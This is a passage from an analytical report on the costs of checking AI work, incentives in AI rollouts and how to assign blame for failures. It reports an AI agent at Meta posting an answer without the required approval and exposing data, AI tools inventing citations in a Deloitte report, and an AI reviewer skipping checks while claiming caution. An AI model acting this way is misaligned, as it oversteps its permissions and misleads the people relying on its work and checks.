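- *r* is the time it takes to redo the task after catching an error.
- *L* is the loss from an error that the check misses, converted into working time.

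The company pays *s* and *c* on every task, and the rest only when the system fails.

Suppose a clerk at the manufacturer takes an hour to reconcile a supplier's statement with the company's records, so *h* and *r* are both 60 minutes. Instructing an AI system takes 5 minutes and checking its work takes 15. The system is right 90% of the time, and the clerk catches 80% of its errors. If a missed error takes ten hours to sort out later, *L* is 600 and the expected cost of delegating is

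5 + 15 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 600) = 36.8 minutes.

Delegation therefore saves about 23 minutes per statement. But if a missed error loses the company the equivalent of 100 hours, perhaps because it pays a large false claim, *L* is 6,000 and the expected time for delegation rises to 144.8 minutes. The clerk should then do the work by hand, even though the system is no less accurate. The expected times are equal when *L* is 1,760 minutes, or about 29 hours.

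A manager who timed the clerk would not see this difference, because the clerk spends an average of 24.8 minutes per statement in both cases. The loss from missed errors comes later and often falls on someone else. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts a "stopwatch view" of time saved, which ends when the worker hands over the result, with a "ledger view" that includes the cost of errors in the result.

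The condition also assumes that the clerk never makes a mistake. Suppose the clerk gets 2% of statements wrong when working alone and nobody notices. When *L* is 6,000, the total for doing the work by hand is then 180 minutes. The total for delegating is about 154 minutes, including the effect of the clerk's mistakes when redoing statements, so delegating is better after all. A company that compares an AI system with a perfect employee will reject some systems it should use.

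### Better checking or a better model

| Change to the example | Expected cost if *L* = 600 | Expected cost if *L* = 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 minutes | 144.8 minutes |
| The model makes half as many errors (*p* = 0.95) | 28.4 | 82.4 |
| The check catches 95% of errors (*d* = 0.95) | 28.7 | 55.7 |
| The check takes 5 minutes and still catches 80% (*c* = 5) | 26.8 | 134.8 |
| Nobody checks (*c* = 0, *d* = 0) | 65.0 | 605.0 |

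When a missed error is very costly, raising the share of errors caught from 80% to 95% makes delegation worthwhile, but halving the model's error rate does not. When a missed error costs less, a faster check saves more than halving the error rate, because the company saves ten minutes on every statement.

A more accurate model can help as much as better checking. Catching 95% of errors instead of 80% cuts missed errors by three-quarters. A model that made a quarter as many errors would do slightly better, because the clerk would also redo fewer statements. The manufacturer can't retrain the model, but it can have the system link every figure to its source invoice, which might make the check faster and more thorough.

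*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of realistic professional tasks, includes a similar calculation. On average, professionals took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced its version in under five minutes, and experts preferred it to the human one 39% of the time. If the professional reviews every attempt and redoes the other 61%, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With the older GPT-4o, it is slower.

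Redoing all 61% is a harsh assumption. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing attempts, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the professional redid only that share of the losing attempts, the process would be about 2.2 times as fast. But the calculation assumes that the review catches every bad result, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

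Lijo points out that even a perfect model that answered instantly would make the process at most 3.7 times as fast if every review still took 109 minutes. To speed it up further, the company has to review faster or stop reviewing some of the work.

Dropping the check altogether makes sense once errors are rare enough. In the manufacturer's example, the 15-minute check stops being worthwhile when the model is right more than 96.5% of the time if *L* is 600, or 99.7% if *L* is 6,000. But showing that a model is that accurate takes a lot of checking. By the statistical rule that Lijo uses, the clerk would have to check about 85 statements in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the model meets the first threshold, and about 950 for the second.

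### METR's trials with software developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that compared how long work took with and without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. For those tasks, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

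Tasks took developers 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A company relying on their estimates might have bought more of the tool, wrongly believing that it saved time.

Checking was one of several things that took up the developers' time. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the developers spent about 9% of that time, or roughly 11 minutes, reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers. The projects were large and old, and the developers had a lot of knowledge about them that the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects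 or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time.

The slowdown is also less certain than its fame suggests. When Lijo reanalysed the data with a method suited to small samples, the interval barely included zero. The data also can't show how often AI helped, because nobody did the same task both with and without it. AI could have sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI changed task times by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero.

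METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, presumably the ones where it would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially.

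In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts that the gains are this large. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven respondents who gave especially high answers, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

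The 19% slowdown therefore applies to expert developers using early-2025 tools and doesn't measure the effect of today's coding agents. Developers are probably faster with AI now, but METR's data can't show by how much. The gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is a more lasting warning for companies that judge a rollout by asking staff how much time it saves.

### Review queues for AI-written code

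At most software companies, another developer has to review code before it goes live. If AI speeds up only the writing, reviewers can become a bottleneck, like the engineer who checks the manufacturer's price quotations. Dubach (2026), in an article on coding tools, estimates that writing code is 25–35% of the work of developing software. Doubling the speed of writing would then save at most 12.5–17.5% of the total work, even if reviewers keep up.

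Review queues can get long even before reviewers reach their limit. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle an average of 22 changes a day. In a standard queueing model, where changes arrive at random and review times vary, a change takes an average of half a day to get through review if developers submit 20 a day, one day if they submit 21, and two days if they submit 21.5. The delay quadruples though submissions rise by only 7.5%. At 23 a day, submissions exceed what reviewers can handle, and the queue keeps growing.

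AI can also make each change slower to review. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the expected size of the task. In Lijo's analysis of the data, they spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing their code after review, compared with 9.7 without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Few companies publish how long their code waits for review, so there is little direct evidence. Dubach reports that DORA, a research programme on software delivery, linked AI adoption to both higher throughput and greater instability. If review were a complete bottleneck, throughput wouldn't have risen. The instability could come from reviewers approving more code without looking closely, or from larger changes or weak tests.

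A company could have a second AI check the code, but that costs money too. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that checking every step of a coding agent's work raised the total cost to between 2.1 and 3.9 times that of running the agent alone. The savings from checks came close to covering their cost only when the checks were infrequent or helped the agent finish in far fewer steps. Even if checking quadruples the total cost, an AI reviewer may be much cheaper than an hour of a developer's time. But it shortens the queue for human review only if people can skip the changes it approves.

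### Work that the recipient has to check

An employee can avoid the work of checking AI output by sending it to a colleague unread. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) calls the result "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but is of little use. The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers, and 40% said they had received workslop in the past month.

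BetterUp reports that recipients spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes on each instance of workslop. It converts that time into a cost of $186 a month per employee and more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 workers. These two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, because $9 million a year spread over all employees is about $75 each a month.

Even that overstates the waste. According to BetterUp, dealing with an instance took about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. The sender would have needed about an hour and a half, so most of the recipient's time went to work the sender should have done. The company's net loss is closer to the extra 20 minutes, plus the time the sender spent on the bad version and any ill feeling it caused.

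In *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, Collins (2025) raised the more basic objection that the survey has no comparison. It covered poor work that respondents believed was AI-generated, but not poor work that people wrote themselves or good work that AI helped with. People who send careless AI memos may have sent careless memos before they used AI. Respondents also had to guess which work came from AI and estimate the time they lost. BetterUp also sells a platform that it advertises as a way to get better results from AI.

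The survey is therefore good evidence that the problem is common, though not that AI makes companies less productive overall. A follow-up article, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), reported that 53% of respondents admitted sending such work at least some of the time. This figure is fairly convincing because people have little reason to confess to this falsely.

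In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) said AI moved work to recipients, who had to verify claims, cut unnecessary text or redo the task. One said that attaching a note asking the reader to check the AI's accuracy was like "subcontracting the work to ME!"

The recipient is often a poor choice of checker because they first have to work out what the document is for and which sources it should rely on, which the sender usually knows already. If five people receive the same report, all five may check it, or each may assume that someone else has. When the sender skips the check, *c* in the break-even condition passes to someone else and usually rises.

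Some businesses check AI work before sending it out. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) draws on interviews with people at small firms in Kenya and Nigeria who used AI for client-facing work. Much of their effort had shifted from writing text to verifying it and tracing the sources of its claims. They sometimes abandoned an AI draft because it got the local context wrong and would have taken too much work to fix.

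### Deloitte Australia's refunded report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces the conditions attached to welfare payments. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed false references in the published report and alerted journalists. Fortune (2025) reported in October that the errors included academic papers that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

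Deloitte had used AI for two minor jobs at the end of the project. In a September letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) said its staff had asked AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. DEWR had approved a separate AI tool for analysing computer code, but according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, the errors probably came from the two minor jobs.

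The letter says that staff were trained on the importance of comparing AI output with its sources, and that they reviewed the material before using it. Their review corrected some errors and missed others. In October, Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, went further in the company's apology to DEWR, accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts could be true if someone looked at the citations but didn't open the sources.

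CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value. The company maintained that the review's substance still stood, according to Malay Mail (2025). That may be true, since the AI was formatting footnotes rather than judging the welfare system, but readers who find an invented court quotation have good reason to doubt the rest. Correcting the report took months. DEWR asked for a personal assurance that Deloitte would verify every correction. DEWR then replaced the corrected report with another version in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

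The break-even condition clearly favoured a careful check in this case. If looking up a citation takes three minutes, checking a hundred takes five hours, which is trivial compared with a refund of A$97,000 and the damage to Deloitte's reputation. The AI models behind the firm's tool, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were old by mid-2025, and a newer one would probably have invented fewer sources. But a proper check would have caught the false references whichever model produced them.

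### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, can make a company's human check ineffective. Someone still approves every result, as the procedure requires, but *d* in the break-even condition is close to zero.

In an experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that resembled their ordinary work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Lijo reports that consultants without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. A third group, which also received an overview of how to write prompts, took 26.2 minutes and was right 60% of the time. By Lijo's calculation, using the AI was worthwhile only if someone could find and fix a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

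The model is old, but the combination of speed and errors could mean that people trusted it too much, or that they saw little at stake in an experiment and reasonably chose not to spend long checking. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Lijo's own experiment isolates the effect of misplaced trust, though the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs, each with nine financial figures, and could look up the true numbers in company filings. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained an error. No errors got through when the reviewer knew the true rate. When Lijo told it that only 3% were wrong, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed.

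Telling the AI reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment tested only one model, and the instructions specified the costs of checking, so the result is not direct evidence about people. But it suggests that replacing a complacent human reviewer with an AI may not solve the problem.

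People may also skip checks without being biased. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who does the checking while the employer bears much of the loss from errors. In the manufacturer's example with *L* at 600, suppose a missed error causes the clerk only 100 minutes of trouble. Spending 15 minutes on every check is then not worthwhile for the clerk, who approves each statement after 5 minutes of instructing the system. The company's expected total, in work and losses from errors, is 65 minutes per statement, more than if the clerk had never used AI. Huang and colleagues also show that a tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can lead one worker to check carefully and another not to check at all.

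A clerk who wrongly believes that the system is nearly perfect needs accurate information about its errors. If a clerk has correctly worked out that checking isn't worth the effort, warnings about over-trust would do little, and the clerk needs a different reason to check.

Better models can make human checks weaker, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose a new model raises accuracy on supplier statements from 90% to 99%, and after months of clean results the clerk catches only 30% of the remaining errors instead of 80%. Errors now get through in 0.7% of statements, down from 2%. But with *L* at 6,000, delegation takes about 62 minutes per statement and still isn't quite worthwhile. If the clerk had stayed as alert as before, it would take about 32.

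A company can reduce this problem by having the clerk review only the statements most likely to contain errors. It can also measure *d* by planting errors and counting how many the clerk finds, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Approval records can't be used to measure *d* because they would look the same whether the clerk caught 80% of the errors or none.

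## Incentives that lead companies to deploy or misuse AI

In what economists call the principal-agent problem, one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf, but the two have different aims. Because the agent knows more about the work, the principal can't easily tell whether it is getting what it wanted. For example, a clerk may approve statements without reading them because the employer bears the loss.

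The "agent" in this theory is a person or a firm, not software. In an AI rollout, executives act for shareholders, managers and staff act for executives, and vendors act for the companies that buy from them. Any of these agents can gain from a rollout that doesn't help the company, or lose from one that would.

### Executives who need an AI plan

In a survey that WRITER (2026) published in April, 75% of executives said their company's AI strategy was "more for show" than for internal guidance. WRITER, which sells a platform for AI agents, ran the survey with the research firm Workplace Intelligence around the turn of the year. They surveyed 1,200 executives and 1,200 other employees in the United States and western Europe.

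In the same survey, 64% of chief executives feared losing their job if they failed to lead their company through the AI transition. That fear gives them a reason to produce a plan quickly, whether or not it will work. A chief executive can more easily excuse an AI project that fails alongside everyone else's than a decision to stay out, which they may be alone in having to explain to their board.

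The 75% figure needs some caution. In the same survey, 97% of executives said AI had been beneficial and 48% said its adoption had been a massive disappointment, so at least 45% agreed with both. Both can be true of one company, but the overlap suggests that many respondents readily agreed with strongly worded statements. A strategy "for show" may also be fairly innocent, since companies write strategy documents partly for investors and run the work from budgets and project plans.

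Investors reward these announcements less than executives may expect. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes a study of American public companies over five years. When a company announced job cuts because of AI, its share price barely moved on average. Some shares jumped, including those of the payments company Block, but in more than half of cases the reaction was negative or close to zero. Emerging Europe's *Plug and pray* reports that companies mentioned AI on a record 331 earnings calls in one autumn season, and that their shares gained less than those of companies that didn't mention it. Investors may already have expected the news. Even so, executives' fear of the board seems to explain hasty plans better than any dependable rise in the share price.

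Companies also cut jobs before they have evidence that their AI can do the work. The Return on AI Institute surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that only 2% of their organisations had made large cuts because of AI already in use, while almost 60% had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of future gains. HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* quotes the institute's claim that anticipatory cuts are "thirty times" the number that followed real use. That ratio seems to be 60 divided by 2, so it compares cuts of any size, including planned ones, with large cuts only. Bacudo also applies the 60% figure to hiring, while HRD applies it to headcount.

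In May, Fortune (2026) reported on a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of the companies that had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80% had reduced their workforce, whether or not the technology was paying off. If AI had taken over the work, there would probably have been more cuts where it worked better. Large companies cut jobs for many reasons, and AI sounds better to investors than weak sales as an explanation. Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) points out that companies have reasons both to over-report and to under-report AI layoffs.

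Premature cuts are probably less common than these figures suggest. In the much more representative survey by Yotzov and colleagues, over 90% of firms reported that AI had not affected employment. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), about twice as many respondents had expected AI to shrink their workforce over the past year as said it had.

### Targets for using AI

Executives who have promised an AI transformation need to show that it is happening, and AI use is much easier to count than results. Many software companies count tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which vendors often bill for.

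Gergely's newsletter for software engineers, *The Pulse*, collected accounts of what staff did in response. At Salesforce, a desktop widget showed engineers their own AI spending next to an expected minimum of $170 a month. Some asked the AI for whole programs they would never use. Others looked up their colleagues' spending, which everyone could see, and aimed for slightly above the average. A Microsoft engineer who was worried about job security admitted asking the AI questions that the documentation already answered, though this took ten times as long. The engineer also admitted having it build prototypes only to throw them away.

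At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 colleagues, who used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely estimates the cost at $900 million at list prices and perhaps $100 million or more after discounts. Even $100 million is nearly $1,200 per employee for one month, over three times what the median firm in the American CFO survey expected to spend per employee in a year. Engineers told Gergely that much of the use was wasteful, but nobody has published a measurement of the waste. One engineer suspected that Meta wanted records of heavy use to train its own coding model. If so, some of the apparent waste was useful to the company.

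IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* explains the inflation of token counts by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Amazon staff inflated their counts even though the company's leaders had said they would not use them in performance reviews. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meta and Amazon had scrapped their internal tracking. Other employers have continued to track AI use. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report from November about workplaces that require staff to use a specific number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms.

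There is a reasonable case for usage targets. DORA, the research programme on software delivery, argues that a leaderboard can get hesitant developers to try new tools, and that a team can't benefit from tools it doesn't use. Shopify had a token leaderboard in 2025 and considers it a success. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the biggest spenders what they were working on, and the company cut off access when someone's spending spiked. It later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that people wouldn't compete to top it. The account of its success is mostly Thawar's own, but employees who expect to explain a $1,000 bill have a reason to avoid wasteful use.

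The head of Cognition, which sells a coding agent, told Fortune that companies should rank engineers by output instead. This helps only if companies can measure output well. As Gergely notes, software companies once counted lines of code, which programmers could easily inflate with filler.

### The "doom loop"

In August 2026, Ryan Roslansky, the Microsoft executive in charge of Office and LinkedIn, complained about a clearly AI-generated document. He had his own AI summarise it and learned nothing new. "This is a doom loop," he wrote in a post that Windows Central reproduced in *Microsoft executive vice president bemoans employees sending him "AI slop"*. By October the phrase had appeared in headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Tech Bosses Reportedly Realise AI Budgets Simply Fund Workers Churning Out Work* (2026), which reported that companies were rethinking AI because of poor output, weak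 oversight and unclear gains.

Incentives could sustain such a loop. If managers reward visible activity, staff will write more and longer documents. Their colleagues can't read them all, so they ask AI for summaries. Careless writing then has few consequences for the sender, because hardly anyone reads the original, and the volume keeps growing. The evidence for this account is mostly executives' anecdotes. Surveys show that workers often pass low-quality work to colleagues, but not that the practice reinforces itself.

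Managers may also penalise employees for using AI after asking them to use it. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging the work itself. Employees who hadn't used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had. An employee with a usage target and a suspicious boss does best by using AI heavily and not mentioning it, so readers can't tell which reports need a closer check.

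### Staff who expect to be replaced

The manufacturer's clerk knows which of three entries for the same supplier is current. If the company plans to replace the clerk with an AI agent, the clerk has little reason to write this down and some reason to let the agent fail.

WRITER reported that 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. But its examples of sabotage include using unapproved tools and entering company information into public ones, as well as refusing to use AI. Someone who pastes a contract into a public chatbot to finish sooner is breaking a security rule but isn't resisting AI. WRITER also surveyed only employees who already used generative AI at work, so it missed anyone who refused to use it at all.

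In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 2,000 American and British managers to watch one of three two-minute videos. One summarised evidence that AI displaces workers, another summarised evidence that it raises productivity, and a neutral one described AI companies. Managers who watched the displacement video were much less willing to adopt or promote AI, with about two-thirds of them less willing than the neutral group's average. They were also slightly less willing to hire, so they weren't simply choosing people over machines. The productivity video made no clear difference on average, probably because most managers already believed its message. The study measured intentions straight after the video, and some of these managers may still do as their executives ask.

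J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* describes the strongest field evidence, a trial with football makers in Pakistan that didn't involve AI. Researchers gave some firms a new cutting die that wasted less material and lowered total costs by about 1%, a useful gain for firms with an average profit margin of 8%. After 15 months, only five firms had adopted it. Cutters earned a fixed sum per piece, and the die slowed them down while they learned to use it. Some of them told the owners that the die didn't work.

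The researchers then offered workers at a randomly chosen half of the firms that had the die a bonus of about a month's pay if they could show the owner that they had mastered using it. Within six months, five of 13 firms in the bonus group adopted the die, compared with none of 13 in the group that received only a reminder and a new demonstration. The difference is statistically significant despite the small numbers. The bonus was too small to cover the firms' costs of switching, so it probably worked by changing what the workers did and told the owners.

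Employees who resist AI may be right about its quality, since they see a tool's mistakes before executives do. Ma's study of Glassdoor reviews found that employees complained of poor training and doubted that AI made them more productive, although their harshest comments were about job security. HRD reports that executives in the Return on AI Institute's survey considered workforce resistance only a small barrier to adoption. In the football makers' case, researchers measured the die's savings and confirmed that it saved money. Few companies have measured their AI tools that carefully, so an owner who hears "it doesn't work" often can't tell whether this is self-interest or good advice.

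The pattern of refusals can help show why staff avoid AI. Staff who distrust its quality are likely to avoid it on the tasks it gets wrong and use it on others, and a promise of job security probably won't change that. Staff who are protecting their jobs have reason to avoid it even where it is accurate, and such a promise would probably make them more willing to use it.

Ma goes further and argues that fear of layoffs lowers productivity. Glassdoor comments about AI became sharply more negative when companies announced AI layoffs, and companies whose staff wrote more positively about AI were more productive. But employees at a badly run company with poor tools would also write negative reviews and get less done. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) notes that the reviews don't represent the whole workforce, since people choose whether to post.

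### What vendors charge for

Vendors usually know much more than buyers about how often their systems fail, because they see results from many customers while each buyer sees only its own pilot. How vendors use that knowledge depends partly on how they charge.

A vendor that charges per seat earns the same whether or not employees use the assistant, so it gains from selling licences for a whole office, at least until renewal. A vendor that charges per token earns more when an agent takes a roundabout route or has to try again. An agent that needs five attempts can bring in five times as much as one that succeeds on the first. Gergely calls competitive token use great for AI vendors and bad for everyone else. The Decoder reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used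 too few of them. Competition limits this problem, because a buyer who notices the waste can switch to a cheaper model.

Some vendors of customer-service AI charge for outcomes instead, such as each question the system resolves without a person. This gives the vendor a reason to make the system work, and the buyer pays nothing for unused licences. But the contract has to define an outcome, and the vendor then has a reason to produce whatever meets the definition.

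Suppose the manufacturer pays its AI vendor $1 for every customer question the AI closes by itself. The manufacturer receives 400 hard questions a month, and the AI can answer only 30% of them correctly. Half the customers who get a wrong answer give up, and the other half ask for a person. If the AI escalates all 400 questions, the vendor earns nothing from them. If the AI attempts them all, the vendor bills $260, of which $120 is for correct answers and $140 is for wrong answers that led customers to give up.

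The manufacturer could fine the vendor for wrong answers. If it audits a tenth of the closed questions, it will find about 14 of the 140 errors, so each fine would have to be about $19 to make guessing unprofitable. Auditing also takes staff time, so outcome pricing doesn't remove the work of oversight. Payment based on Commonwealth Bank's count of conversations resolved within its messaging channel would have the same weakness.

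Paying per outcome can also distort the buyer's behaviour. A company might dispute outcomes it doesn't want to pay for, or send the vendor only its hardest cases. Making staff hard to reach already saves the company money and would also let the vendor close more questions, but it hurts customers, who have no part in the contract.

### Did incentives cause the failure?

Companies whose AI rollouts succeed, like nearly all companies, have ambitious executives, worried staff and vendors with sales targets. In 2025, Shopify's chief executive told managers to prove that AI couldn't do a job before they hired a person. That is at least as much pressure as staff faced at many firms that wasted money on AI.

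Finding bad incentives after a failure is therefore weak evidence that they caused it. Suppose 80% of failed rollouts followed a strategy that was mostly for show, and so did 70% of successful ones. If half of all rollouts fail, learning that a company's strategy was mostly for show raises the chance that its rollout failed from 50% to only 53%. WRITER asked executives about their strategies but did not publish how often such strategies appeared in failed rollouts compared with successful ones.

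Explaining a failed rollout by incentives can also become impossible to disprove. If staff use a tool heavily, one can say they are chasing a target, and if they avoid it, that they are protecting their jobs. The explanation is useful only if it predicts something that we would not expect from unreliable models or poor data.

The football trial shows how to test it, because the researchers changed the workers' pay but not the die. A company could do the same with an AI tool by guaranteeing the jobs of randomly chosen teams, then comparing their use of the tool and their output with those of other teams. Removing a target is an easier test. Meta took down its leaderboard but has not published how its token use or software output changed afterward. If token use fell sharply while engineers finished as much software as before, the leaderboard had been causing waste. If both fell, that would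 suggest some of the use was productive.

The most useful evidence on whether incentives caused a particular failure is a record of what people knew when they decided. If testers warned that an agent was sending payments to the wrong suppliers, and a manager launched it anyway to meet a bonus deadline, incentives are a convincing cause. If the pilot's results looked good, a manager with no bonus at stake would probably have launched it too. Klarna is closer to the first case than most, because its chief executive said that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and he had little reason to admit this falsely. The public evidence on Commonwealth Bank is equally consistent with an executive who ignored the call figures because they wanted savings and with an honest mistake about staffing.

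## How to tell which cause was responsible

A record of what people knew can show that a manager ignored a warning, but not that the rollout would have worked if the manager had listened. To judge that, one has to compare the real rollout with an imagined one that differs in a single respect. Would it have succeeded, all else equal,

1. with a more reliable model?
2. with cheaper checking, so that the same working time catches more errors?
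3. with different incentives for the people who bought, ran or used the system?

Courts apply a similar test when they ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" someone's negligence. If the answer to any of the three questions is yes, the corresponding cause contributed to the failure. If all three answers are no, that suggests an ordinary cause, such as bad data, or a combination of causes.

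### Why shares of blame don't add up to one

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. According to the Australian Computer Society, an AI agent posted an answer without waiting for the employee's approval, and the answer was wrong. A colleague followed it, which gave engineers access to a large amount of user and company data that they had no permission to see. No one noticed for nearly two hours.

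Meta said the leak wouldn't have happened if the engineer had known better or "did other checks". The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) treats it as direct harm from an AI system that acted without authorisation. These accounts can both be right, because either a correct answer from the AI or a more careful engineer would have prevented the leak.

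If a failure required both a wrong answer from the agent and a careless reader, fixing either one would have prevented all of it. In that sense each is 100% responsible, and the shares add up to 200%, so it makes little sense to ask whether the agent was 40% or 60% to blame.

The answers can also all be no, even when the causes are specific to AI. In the earlier example of the clerk who reconciles supplier statements, the work takes 60 minutes by hand. The AI system gets 10% of statements wrong, the clerk's check catches 80% of the errors, and each missed error causes a loss equivalent to 100 hours.

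| Change to the example | Expected time per statement | Does delegation pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 144.8 minutes | No |
| The model gets 5% wrong | 82.4 | No |
| The check catches 90% of errors | 85.4 | No |
| Both of these changes | 52.7 | Yes |
| The model gets 3% wrong | 57.4 | Yes |
| The check catches 95% of errors | 55.7 | Yes |

Neither halving the model's errors nor halving the errors the clerk misses is enough alone, but doing both is. With slightly larger improvements, either one is enough. Which cause was responsible therefore depends on how large an improvement one imagines, so anyone who blames the model should specify how much better a model they have in mind.

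A perfect model would rescue almost any rollout, so imagining one doesn't help identify the cause. To judge whether the company chose badly, it is fairer to imagine the best model it could have bought at the time. To judge whether the problem will go away, the right comparison is with a model it could buy a year later.

Holding all else equal is also hard in practice. A clerk who gets a better model may check its work less carefully, and a company that hears its agent has improved may give it riskier work.

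After a failure, a company can investigate the first two questions fairly directly. It can run the failed cases through a newer model with the same instructions and permissions. It can also give some reviewers a better tool, plant errors in the work they check, and count how many more they catch than the other reviewers. Incentives are harder to test afterwards because staff will still remember that they were expecting layoffs.

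### Why insiders and outsiders report different causes

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations stop building or using AI systems. They drew up six categories of factors from about 160 academic papers, news articles and other sources, then looked for these factors in two sets of real cases.

One set came from the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. Of its 2,109 entries in October 2025, 91 described a system that an organisation had abandoned, and 77 of those systems had already been in live use. For the other set, the researchers surveyed 28 practitioners, such as engineers, data scientists and product managers. They described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and 5 that they thought shouldn't have gone ahead but did.

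| Factor | Public incidents (91) | Survey: abandoned (12) | Survey: should have been abandoned (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 | 0 |
| Feedback from staff, users or the public | 48 | 6 | 2 |
| Legal concerns | 38 | 1 | 0 |
| Development problems | 26 | 11 | 3 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3 | 8 | 1 |

The incident counts come from the paper's text. Its summary table lists 23 instead of 26 for development problems and 10 instead of 3 for organisational dynamics, and differs slightly on public feedback and legal concerns. Even if the correct count is 10, organisational dynamics appear in only 11% of the public incidents, compared with two-thirds of the abandoned systems in the survey.

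The columns add up to far more than the number of cases because most systems had several factors. The average is about 2.2 factors per public incident and 2.9 per abandoned system in the survey.

The two sources differ so much mainly because of how cases get into them. People add entries to the database when a system causes harm or controversy, so ethical concerns are likely to be common there, as Chappidi and Singh themselves point out. A journalist can show that a hiring tool treats women unfairly, but usually can't see the budget meeting at which its sponsor lost interest. Product managers know about such meetings and about projects that ended long before any customer saw them.

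Insiders' accounts have limits too. The researchers recruited through professional networks such as LinkedIn, and 12 abandoned systems are too few to estimate how common any cause is. Respondents were also describing their own projects, and an engineer may find it easier to report that the data were poor than that the team built the wrong thing.

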